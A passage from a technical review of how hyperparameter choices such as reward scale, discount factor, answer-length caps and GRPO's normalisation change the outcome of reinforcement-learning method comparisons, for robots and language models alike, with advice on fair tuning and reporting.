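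Some of the nine games may differ only by chance, since 56 separate tests at the 5% level would give about three significant results even if no game truly differed. When the threshold is divided by 56 to correct for this, four games still differ (Atlantis, ChopperCommand, DoubleDunk and Krull), and only ChopperCommand does after the change to the episode limit. The gap between the three better implementations and the other two is far too large to be chance.

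### When a change of code alters advice about reward scale

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the implementation could alter a study's conclusions. They replicated experiments from *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Henderson and colleagues, 2017), which recommended settings for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG learns from stored transitions, and its policy outputs one action instead of a distribution. They trained DDPG on HalfCheetah with the Stable-Baselines3 code and compared three values each for network size, reward scale and batch size.

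| Setting | Original finding | Finding with Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Layers of 400 and 300 units clearly best | Level with two layers of 100 units |
| Reward scale | No scaling clearly best | All three scales level |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

Hundal and colleagues describe the first two outcomes as flipped, though in both cases a clear winner became a tie rather than losing to the other option. Each option had five runs and the test for declaring a winner was demanding, so the comparison may also have missed a moderate difference. Still, a researcher who turned off reward scaling because of the original study might have gained nothing in Stable-Baselines3.

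Islam and colleagues had warned that DDPG's reward scale made results hard to reproduce. They also observed that papers left out hyperparameters and so reported different baseline scores for TRPO and DDPG, which made comparisons unfair. According to the replication, even a reported reward scale may have a different effect in another implementation.

### A ranking that survived tuning

Some differences between methods are large enough to persist when settings change. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared PPO's loss with five others in the same program: a plain policy gradient; V-trace, which corrects for data from an older policy; AWR and V-MPO, which give more weight to actions with higher advantages; and a loss that raises the probability of every action with a positive advantage. For each of five robots, they sampled 2,000 combinations of loss, loss-specific settings, learning rate and number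 of passes over the data, and ran each with three seeds.

PPO's loss did best on four of the robots and was among the best on HalfCheetah. A random search can favour a loss that works with almost any settings over one that needs careful tuning, so the researchers also compared the losses at their best loss-specific settings. PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three. It also had fewer chances to do well by luck, because the comparison included only four clipping thresholds for PPO but eight values of AWR's main setting and nine of V-MPO's.

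The plain policy gradient and V-trace performed worst on every robot. The researchers attribute this to repeated use of the same data, since neither loss keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data. They conclude that some way of keeping the two policies close is crucial. This can be consistent with the good scores of Engstrom and colleagues' unclipped PPO, because its low learning rates also limited how much the policy changed.

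The result is strong evidence that PPO's loss has a real advantage, because all six losses shared the same implementation. But the settings outside the sampled group stayed close to PPO's defaults, with γ = 0.99, no entropy bonus and unrolls of eight steps. Researchers had developed most of those defaults for PPO, and another loss might do better with a different discount or longer unrolls. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend tuning γ for each environment, but they did not do so in this comparison. They also say they did not intend to rank the losses in general, since some were designed for other conditions.

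### How well each case isolates one setting

Sullivan and colleagues' Atari experiment is the best evidence that one of the four settings can determine the result of a comparison. Two methods that tied with reward clipping were far apart without it. However, clipping both shrinks large rewards and makes them count the same as small ones. Multiplying the rewards by a constant for each game would separate these effects.

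The GRPO experiment isolates γ, but only within one method. To show that γ changes which method wins, it would need curves for both PPO and GRPO over the same range of discounts. The comparison of PPO with TRPO comes last because so many settings changed together, even though it is the only case where two well-known algorithms clearly swap ranks and the confidence intervals are narrow. No case isolates unroll length or the entropy coefficient in a comparison between methods.

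| Case, from most to least isolated | What changed | One of the four settings? | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with and without DreamerV3 techniques | Reward clipping | Yes, reward scale | A tie became a clear win |
| GRPO on HalfCheetah | γ | Yes | GRPO went from its worst result to its best; no matched test against PPO |
| Q-Prop and TRPO | Normalisation of one term | No, but it made reward scale matter | Q-Prop's gain depended on it |
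| Three PPO implementations | Episode limit | No | Significant differences disappeared in three of nine games |
| Reward scales in DDPG | The whole implementation | Reward scale was the choice under test | A clear winner became a tie |
| PPO and TRPO | A bundle of extras, with separate tuning | Reward scale, among others | PPO's lead shrank on two robots and reversed on one |

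## The same choices in training language models

Researchers also use policy-gradient methods to train language models, for example to solve mathematics problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe this as a decision process much like the walker's. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The episode ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a length limit. An automatic checker then assigns a single reward based on the final answer.

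All four settings have a counterpart:

| Setting for robots | Counterpart for language models | Common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale c | Rewards for right and wrong answers, and any division by a standard deviation | 1 and 0, or 1 and −1 |
| Discount factor γ | The same | 1 |
| Unroll length K | Cap on answer length | About 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in the studies below |
| Entropy coefficient τ | Weight β of a KL penalty, or an entropy bonus | Often 0 when a checker supplies the reward |

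### Why γ is usually 1

With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 after 1,000 tokens is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 at the first token. A correct answer half as long would be worth about 150 times as much, so training would strongly favour short answers. To keep half of the reward's weight over 12,000 tokens, γ would have to be about 0.99994. Setting γ to 1 avoids this preference for short answers and matches the usual score, the share of questions the model answers correctly.

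In PPO, λ causes a similar problem. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an unexpected reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³ in the first token's advantage, so updates to the early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. GRPO avoids this by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. But one mistake at the end then penalises all the correct steps before it, as Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GTPO and GRPO-S*.

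### Reward scale and the KL penalty

When human ratings supply the reward, a second network usually learns to predict them. Its predictions are reliable only for answers similar to its training data, so researchers penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. For a single question, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

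r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = constant

The optimal policy is therefore

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the rewards by c changes the exponent to cr(y)/β, which is the same as dividing β by c. (The ratio c/τ plays the same role for an entropy bonus.)

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 1/16 of the time, and β = 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e² ≈ 7.4 and is right 33% of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 55 and the policy is right 78% of the time. Changing the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1 therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, even if the settings table lists the same β.

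Liu, Chen and colleagues remove the penalty by setting β to 0. They argue that a checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also train without the penalty. If there is no entropy bonus either, a common factor c changes only the size of the gradient, and Adam mostly cancels that change. Khatri and colleagues lower the small constant in Adam's denominator to 10⁻¹⁵ so that this also holds for tiny gradients.

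### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

In language-model training, each of GRPO's groups is a set of answers to the same question. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a share p of correct answers, the group's mean is p and its standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer therefore has an advantage of

(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

and a wrong answer has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

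| Share correct | Correct answer, with division | Correct answer, without | Wrong answer, with division | Wrong answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 1/16 | 3.9 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| 15/16 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −3.9 | −0.94 |

Dividing a question's rewards by σ scales them by 2 when half the answers are correct and by 4.1 when one in sixteen is. Each question thus has its own reward scale, which changes as the model learns. A KL penalty with coefficient β has weight βσ relative to the original rewards, so the same β restrains the policy less on very easy and very hard questions.

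Liu, Chen and colleagues call the extra weight on these questions a difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate its exact size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update for a question points from its wrong answers towards its correct ones, and its length is proportional to a factor of σ with the division and σ² without it. In both cases, the factor is largest for evenly split questions. At p = 1/16, it is 48% of its maximum with the division and 23% without it.

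Using a different reward scale for each question can change which policy is best. For large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions, where p is the model's success rate on a question. Without the division by the standard deviation, it maximises the average of p. Suppose one model solves each of two questions 75% of the time, and another solves the first every time and the second 49% of the time. The first model has the higher average success rate, 75% against 74.5%, but GRPO's objective is higher for the second, 2.35 against 2.09. The two objectives conflict only if doing better on one question makes the model worse on another.

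Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. The division raised the share of the training signal that came from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. With eight answers per question, 44% of the groups had only correct or only wrong answers. The advantages in these groups are 0, so the model learns nothing from them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them.

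### Does removing the division help?

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by σ and by answer length. Dividing by length penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer but −0.00025 in a 4,000-token one.

In their main comparison, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as GRPO but produced much shorter wrong answers, so the gain was in efficiency. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each, though the length division is the more obvious cause of the long wrong answers. They also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although it isn't in PPO's formula. Researchers had often taken growing answers as a sign that models were learning to reason, but this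 undocumented division may explain part of the growth.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared normalisation schemes within one training framework, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On easy questions, nearly all answers soon became correct, so σ was very small and dividing by it made training unstable. Removing the division helped on these questions but made little difference on hard ones. The best scheme subtracted the group's mean and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives every question the same scale.

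They combined this scheme with a loss averaged over all tokens and called the result Lite PPO. It beat GRPO and DAPO, so DAPO's extra techniques gave it no advantage over a simpler method in the same framework. But the published configuration lists only one random seed, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

When they normalised with the batch's mean and standard deviation, training often collapsed with rewards of 0 and 1 but worked with −1 and 1. If R is the reward in the first case, the reward in the second is 2R − 1. Normalisation cancels both the factor and the shift, so the advantages should be identical. The difference must come from something else in the code or from chance, so it is poor evidence that the reward scale matters under exact normalisation.

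Khatri and colleagues ran a much larger study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They described each training run with an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where C is the computing time, R the share of correct answers on held-out questions, R₀ its starting value and A its ceiling. The run achieves half of its total gain at C_mid, and B controls how steep the curve is. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results. In a longer test of 16,000 GPU-hours per run, switching from the batch's standard deviation to the group's left the ceiling within 0.02, about the variation between repeated runs. The supposed advantages of each scheme had all but disappeared.

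Gains from other changes also depended on the rest of the setup. In the initial setup, computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing DAPO's loss with the CISPO loss also raised it a lot. In the final setup, undoing either change barely affected the ceiling, although the model still learned faster with CISPO.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found no clear benefit from Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO's accuracy was 0.529 and 0.544 with two seeds, compared with 0.526 for a standard run. This gap is about as large as the difference between seeds, though 80 steps may be too few for a larger gap to appear.

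### When the division matters

Most of these experiments used one right-or-wrong reward. *GDPO* (2026) used two rewards, one for a correct call and one for the correct format, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. Over five runs, removing the division barely changed average accuracy, from 30.18% to 29.26%, but correct formatting fell from 76.33% to 0%. Dr. GRPO recommends this change, but it was harmful here, probably because it made training unstable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also argues that the division stabilises training.

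*AlphaBet* (2026) found a different problem with the division in forecasting. It trained a model to predict events, using a reward that is highest, on average, when the model reports the true probability. The division left accuracy about the same but made the reported probabilities worse, mostly by making them too extreme.

The Brier score of a forecast f is −(f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the forecasts in a group lie close to f, with a standard deviation of s. If the event happens, the score rises with the forecast at a rate of 2(1 − f), and the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − f)s. Dividing the rate by this standard deviation gives an upward push of 1/s, whatever f is. If the event doesn't happen, the push is 1/s downward. For an event with probability q, the average push is therefore (2q − 1)/s. At q = 0.7 this is positive for every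 f, so training drives the forecast towards 1 when it should stop at 0.7.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examined rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With groups of four, theory predicted that the division would move the probability at which the policy settles from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695. The division therefore seems to matter little for a single right-or-wrong reward in a stable setup, but it can change what the model learns when the reward is more complicated.

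### Limits on answer length

When there is no critic to estimate the reward a truncated answer would have earned, an answer that reaches the length limit usually counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. The length limit therefore affects the reward as well as the amount of data.

Khatri and colleagues compared caps of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. The table also includes a run with a larger batch, which had a similar effect. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves.

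| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid, GPU-hours | Share of total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours | Share after 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 90% | Over 99% |
| 32,000 tokens, batch of 768 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 34% | 94% |
| 14,000 tokens, batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 37% | 93% |

The shorter cap looks much better in a short run, but the longer one eventually overtakes it. For a model that starts with a pass rate of 0.3, this happens at about 35,000 GPU-hours, long after most academic comparisons would stop.

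Some researchers leave answers that reach the cap out of training, which is called overlong filtering. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that this helped considerably with a cap of 8,000 tokens, but the benefit largely disappeared at 20,000. Many of the answers cut off at the higher cap were endless repetitions, which the model should learn to avoid. A method with overlong filtering could therefore beat one without it at a low cap but only match it at a higher one.

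Others reduce the reward for long answers. In the version that Khatri and colleagues tested, a correct answer loses nothing up to 12,000 tokens, half a point at 13,000 and a full point at 14,000. Their method instead inserts a phrase between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens telling the model to stop thinking and give its final answer. Replacing this interruption with the penalty did not improve results. They also found that training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers reached the length cap, so a cap that suits one method may destabilise another that produces longer answers.

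### Entropy without a bonus

A language model's entropy usually falls during this kind of training. DAPO slows the fall by raising PPO's upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, instead of adding an entropy bonus. The higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' tests, this improved accuracy for models already trained to follow instructions, but it lowered the accuracy of base models without that training and had little effect on their entropy.

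Higher entropy does not by itself mean better results. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at each training step, but the larger batch scored much higher on separate tests.

Tan and colleagues put entropy into the reward. Among correct answers, their method gives a larger share of the reward to tokens that the model chose with more uncertainty, while keeping the total the same. DAPO's paper reported better results than GRPO, but when Tan and colleagues ran both as baselines on a 7-billion-parameter model, DAPO scored 21.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and GRPO scored 28.4%. The two scored almost the same on MATH 500. Tan and colleagues describe DAPO's main difference from GRPO as a reward of −1 for wrong answers instead of 0. Group normalisation cancels that difference exactly, so the gap probably comes from DAPO's other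 changes or from how well each method's settings suited the model.

### Gains under the same test

Scores also depend on settings that researchers choose after training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that published tests differed in answer limit (3,000 to 32,768 tokens), attempts per question (1 to 64) and temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. On the small tests, changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

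Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested, under the same conditions, several 1.5-billion-parameter models that reinforcement learning had supposedly improved over their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. On AIME 2024, all the gains fell within the starting model's own variation. Gains over base models such as Qwen2.5-Math held up better, though the models trained with reinforcement learning often still scored below versions trained on worked examples and instructions. These results concern whole training recipes, so they don't show which setting was responsible.

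Even the wording around a question can change the apparent gain from training. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before reinforcement learning, scored 7.9% on average with one prompt template and 33.1% with no template. Training on suitable questions raised both scores to about 40%, a gain of about 32 points with the template and 7 without it.

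## Tuning and reporting for fair comparisons

The settings researchers choose for each method can determine which one scores higher in a comparison. In the following made-up example, methods A and B each run with three discount factors on two tasks, with scores normalised so that 0 is poor and 1 is very good.

| γ | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | A, mean | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
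| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

At the usual default of γ = 0.99, A beats B 0.70 to 0.65. If the researchers tune γ separately for each task, A wins 0.95 to 0.80. If they have to use one γ for both tasks, B wins 0.75 to 0.70, and if they pick γ at random, B wins 0.65 to 0.60 on average. All four results are correct, but each compares the methods under a different way of choosing γ.

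| How researchers choose the settings | Question answered | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared defaults | What does a user get without tuning? | The defaults may suit one method better |
| Equal tuning budget for each environment | How good can each method get with this much tuning? | It hides how much a method depends on tuning |
| One setting for all environments | How well does one choice work everywhere? | Some settings should differ between tasks |
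| Random settings | What happens if nobody knows good values? | The result depends on the ranges |
| Fully specified algorithm | What does the method achieve on a new task with no help? | Its developers may have tuned it on the same benchmark |

### Shared defaults

Default settings can be far from the best values. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten methods on 114 datasets. The methods learn from recorded data instead of collecting their own, so PPO was not among them. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the policy that produced the data, six of the methods averaged 0.47 with a library's defaults and 0.93 after tuning, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. The researchers also built new defaults from the median settings of the best runs on other environments, and these reached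 0.70. Tuning also changed the ranking of the methods, with IQL overtaking BCQ on 49 datasets.

Some papers check the defaults before using them. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) tried PPO clipping thresholds from 0.01 to 100 on the task of swinging up a pole, found none much better than 0.2, and kept the standard value for all tasks. This is reasonable evidence for the threshold on that task, but it doesn't show whether γ or the entropy coefficient suited PPO on the other tasks.

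*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran a new hyperparameter search because Brax's defaults came from walking robots without safety limits. Among the shared settings, the discount mattered less than the learning rate. However, shared defaults don't help with a setting that only one method has, such as one safety method's second discount, which applies to the agent's remaining safety budget and equals γ by default. At 0.95 the method failed to enforce the safety limit, and at 0.999 it kept within the limit but earned almost no reward or a negative one.

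### Equal tuning budgets

Tuning each method separately for each environment makes sense if users will do the same. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the final score leaves out the work of tuning. They imagine an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. With enough tuning, it would be optimal even though the algorithm had learned nothing.

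One remedy is to report the score as a function of the search budget. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated robot in a maze. With a single, arbitrarily chosen configuration, its method had an expected success rate of 65%, compared with 39% to 53% for three baselines tuned for the task. The researchers had picked the set of possible configurations, so the choice still reflected some of their knowledge.

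Equal tuning budgets also don't guarantee equally good searches. Twelve configurations may cover one important setting well but three important settings poorly. *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) lets readers judge how well each method was tuned by listing the search space, the number of configurations and the chosen values for every method. Its own method had 12 configurations per search, and one baseline had a much larger grid.

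Noise can also produce the wrong ranking, as Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) found in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting on six small tasks to establish the correct ranking. They then resampled these runs to simulate 10,000 papers with fewer runs per setting. With three runs, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 7% on CartPole. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% on Acrobot.

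A search can also pick a configuration that did well only because its random seeds were lucky. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, therefore recommend testing the chosen configuration on new seeds. They compared several automatic tuning tools, including random search and DEHB, which trains many configurations briefly and continues only the promising ones. The table shows PPO's average reward on three Brax robots with new seeds, with tuning budgets measured in full training runs.

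| Robot | Published settings | DEHB, 16 runs | DEHB, 64 runs | Random search, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 4,288 | 4,696 | 669 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,904 | 4,928 | 8,039 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 3,167 | 5,205 | 325 |

On HalfCheetah, the configurations that random search selected averaged 7,891 on the tuning seeds. A paper that reported this figure for its new method but evaluated its baseline on new seeds could report a large improvement that did not exist.

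DEHB did much better, although its results varied widely between searches. Eimer and colleagues also tried it on IDAAC, a relative of PPO whose developers had used 810 runs to tune it for games with procedurally generated levels. With 64 runs, DEHB found settings that scored higher than the developers' on one of three games and somewhat lower on the other two. Careful automatic tuning is therefore practical for many baselines, but it doesn't always beat a good manual search.

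Their advice on how many seeds to use for tuning is less settled. The checklist recommends at least five, but in their experiments on two simple tasks, tuning on more than three generally worsened results on new seeds.

They recommend tuning as many settings as possible, but none of their search spaces included the discount γ. They tuned the entropy coefficient throughout, the reward scale only on Brax, and K only on simpler tasks with Stable-Baselines3. A researcher who copied these search spaces would not tune the discount, which Andrychowicz and colleagues ranked among PPO's most important settings.

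### One setting for all environments

Patterson and colleagues propose choosing a single setting for a whole set of environments, in four steps:

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Convert each score to the share of all recorded runs in that environment that scored lower.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that setting many more times, for example 100 times per environment, and report the new results.

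Converting results to percentile ranks puts environments with different reward sizes on one scale. A score of 0.25 means a quarter of the runs did worse. Averaging over environments also reduces noise, so the search needs fewer runs per setting.

In their example, four algorithms ranked the same whether they were tuned separately for each of the six tasks or used one setting for all of them. But a deep Q-learning agent that looked reliable when tuned for each task did worse than random play on two of the tasks when it had to use a single setting.

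This protocol is a good test for settings such as the learning rate, which users would like to leave alone. It can be too strict for γ, because the effective horizon in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 0.8 seconds for the walker but 5 seconds for a robot that acts every 0.05 seconds. Requiring the same horizon in seconds, or calculating γ from the time step by a fixed rule, would be fairer than requiring the same γ.

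### Random settings and complete algorithms

Jordan and colleagues want to know which algorithms work well in many environments with little or no tuning. They call an algorithm complete if it needs only basic information about an environment, such as the number of possible actions. PPO is not complete without a rule for choosing its settings.

The simplest rule is to draw the settings at random from a fixed distribution before every run. The average score then includes the bad draws, so a method with a small range of good values scores poorly. The researcher also needs no separate tuning phase, and every run contributes to the estimate of uncertainty. But a wide distribution can make a good algorithm look bad by including values that no experienced user would try.

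A complete algorithm can instead adapt its settings as it learns. Jordan and colleagues allow this if the tuning fits into the same training time and carries nothing over from one trial to the next. Testing algorithms this way is the most demanding option and the closest to what a user with a new task wants. But developers can still choose the adaptation rule by trying many versions on the benchmark, which hides their tuning inside the algorithm.

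### Measuring sensitivity

Few users choose settings at random, as Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) point out in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. They instead measure how much of a method's score depends on tuning it separately for each environment. Let Γ(e, h) be the normalised score in environment e with setting h, and let |E| be the number of environments. The hyperparameter sensitivity is

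Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

The first term is the average score when each environment has its own best setting, and the second is the average score when all environments share the best single setting. In the example at the start of this section, A has a sensitivity of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 and B has 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. A is the better method if the user can tune γ for each task; otherwise B is better.

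Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO on five Brax robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. They compared plain PPO with six versions that each added one form of normalisation. The grid contained five values each of the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, λ and the entropy coefficient τ, for a total of 625 settings. They ran each setting 200 times per robot and version, with three million steps per run, which came to over 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion steps.

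A run's score was its average return over all of training. Scores were normalised separately for each robot by subtracting the 5th percentile of that robot's scores and dividing by the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles.

No version both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalisation raised both. Compressing the critic's targets with symlog lowered the tuned score, perhaps because the five robots' rewards didn't differ enough in size for it to help. Normalising observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to tell.

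The score of the best single setting for all five robots equals the tuned score minus Φ, so the results also show which versions would do well without separate tuning. Ordinary advantage normalisation raised the tuned score more than it raised Φ, so its best single setting beat plain PPO's. The two versions with percentile scaling, which divide advantages by the range of recent returns, raised Φ more than they raised the tuned score. They scored higher than plain PPO when tuned for each robot, but lower when one setting was used for all five.

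Adkins and colleagues also counted how many of the four settings a user has to tune per robot to reach 95% of the tuned score. Percentile scaling without a lower bound increased this number. Whether it beat plain PPO depended on how many settings were tuned, so a comparison that tunes only the learning rate can rank the two methods differently from one that tunes all four.

Normalisation seems to have made τ easier to choose, as its supporters expected. In the settings listed for each robot, τ varied a hundredfold for plain PPO, from 0.001 to 0.1, but only tenfold with any form of advantage normalisation. If only two settings could be tuned, the best pair was τ and λ for plain PPO, and λ and the critic's learning rate with each form of advantage normalisation. Although normalisation made τ less important to tune, it made PPO more dependent on tuning overall.

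The study's grid did not include γ, K or the reward scale, and reward scaling was switched off, so it measures sensitivity to only one of the four settings in this report. The study also left out settings under which a version diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the rest over the runs that did not diverge. Its results therefore exclude failures that a user could encounter.

### Which settings matter most

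If most of the sensitivity comes from a few settings, researchers can spend most of their budget on those. Omi and colleagues estimated each setting's share from about 200 configurations per method and dataset. They calculated the rank correlation ρ between each setting and the score, and divided its size by the total for all settings:

sₕ = |ρₕ| / Σⱼ |ρⱼ|

For BCQ on continuous control tasks, the top three of 11 settings had a median share of 70.9%, compared with 27.3% if all had mattered equally. For ReBRAC, another offline method, the top three of nine had 85.8%, which doesn't fit the range of 54% to 78% across methods given in the paper's summary. The most important settings often changed from one dataset to another.

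The discount was the most important setting for BCQ on continuous control. On Atari, it accounted for only 7% to 9% of the variation in the three methods that used it, while the learning rate accounted for 31% to 56%. A researcher who tuned only the learning rate would do fairly well on Atari but could miss the main source of variation for BCQ on continuous control.

The shares probably understate the importance of γ, because a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. Suppose a method scores 0.55 at γ = 0.95, 0.70 at 0.99 and 0.55 at 0.999. The correlation is zero, even though the choice of γ matters. The experiments also didn't involve PPO or an unroll length, so PPO users can't use them to decide which of the four settings to tune first.

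### Cost, search ranges and environments

The obvious objection to such studies is the amount of compute they need. Adkins and colleagues used about 4.5 GPU-years, and Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours, or about 114 GPU-years. Adding five values each of γ, K and the reward scale to Adkins and colleagues' grid would multiply its compute by 125, to more than 560 GPU-years.

Most papers need far less compute. Using five runs per setting instead of 200 would have cut the 4.5 GPU-years to about 41 GPU-days for all seven versions, or six GPU-days for each. With so few runs, the setting that scores best for each robot will often do so by luck, which inflates Φ and makes tuning look more useful than it is. Researchers can correct this by rerunning the selected settings with new seeds. Five robots give at most ten combinations of robot and setting, so even 200 runs of each would add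 only 2,000 runs.

Random search also avoids the rapid growth in the size of a grid as settings are added. Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 configurations. On continuous control tasks, the ranking of the methods took longer to settle than the scores did. A budget large enough to find a good policy may therefore be too small to show which method is better. They also found that scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of cases, so extra seeds can't make up for a poor search.

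The search range is harder to make fair, because researchers can favour a method by giving it a range close to its best values. Φ uses only the best settings, so adding very bad values doesn't change it much, but leaving out good ones does. The grid in the PPO study stopped at λ = 0.9, below the usual 0.95, and plain PPO did best at that limit on three of the five robots. The smallest τ was 0.001, although 0 is a common default for robots.

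How researchers sample a range also matters, because two papers could report the same range for γ but differ greatly in how much they searched long horizons. Omi and colleagues drew γ between 0.9 and 0.999, evenly on a logarithmic scale. Half of such draws are below 0.948, an effective horizon of about 19 steps, and only 9% are above 0.99. Sampling 1 − γ evenly on a logarithmic scale over the same range would put half of the draws above 0.99.

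Every measure of sensitivity also depends on which environments are tested. In the made-up example, adding an easy task on which every setting scores 1 would reduce A's sensitivity from 0.25 to 0.17. The PPO results mostly held up when Adkins and colleagues left out one robot at a time, but the five robots are fairly similar.

The order of methods by sensitivity to their settings can reverse on less similar tasks. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and measured the share of the best setting's gain that each method kept at its worst setting. On LunarLander, PPO kept 54% and GRPO 86%, but on Acrobot, PPO kept 92% and GRPO 83%. The paper's own method had seemed the least sensitive in an earlier test with three seeds, but a test with ten seeds did not confirm this.

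Testing on more environments makes a comparison more reliable, but the result still depends on which environments are chosen. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 continuous control datasets. With 10 to 15 datasets, about 20% to 25% of the subsets had a different winner from the full set, and with 25 datasets about 10% did. Jordan and colleagues weight environments through a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the environments that make it look worst. This makes it harder to benefit from a convenient selection of environments.

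### Algorithms that need less tuning

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by making algorithms insensitive to reward scale. Return-based scaling cancels constant factors, and PopArt and DreamerV3's techniques have helped agents learn from large rewards.

A method that is unaffected by multiplying all rewards by a constant can still be sensitive to other changes, as the results for percentile scaling show. The new techniques also add settings, such as the percentiles and the speed of the running average. Adkins and colleagues count 24 hyperparameters in PPO and 41 in DreamerV3. The extra settings are not a problem if the same values work everywhere, but researchers have to test that. A direct test is to multiply all rewards by 0.01, 1 and 100 and check whether the scores stay the same.

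Automatic tuning during a run can remove the need to choose other settings by hand. *ULTHO* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets PPO switch between candidate values of five settings, including the entropy coefficient and the learning rate. Before each update, it favours values after which the critic has predicted high returns, with a bonus for values it has rarely tried. This improved on PPO with its published settings in all five Atari games tested, and used far less computation than methods that train many agents.

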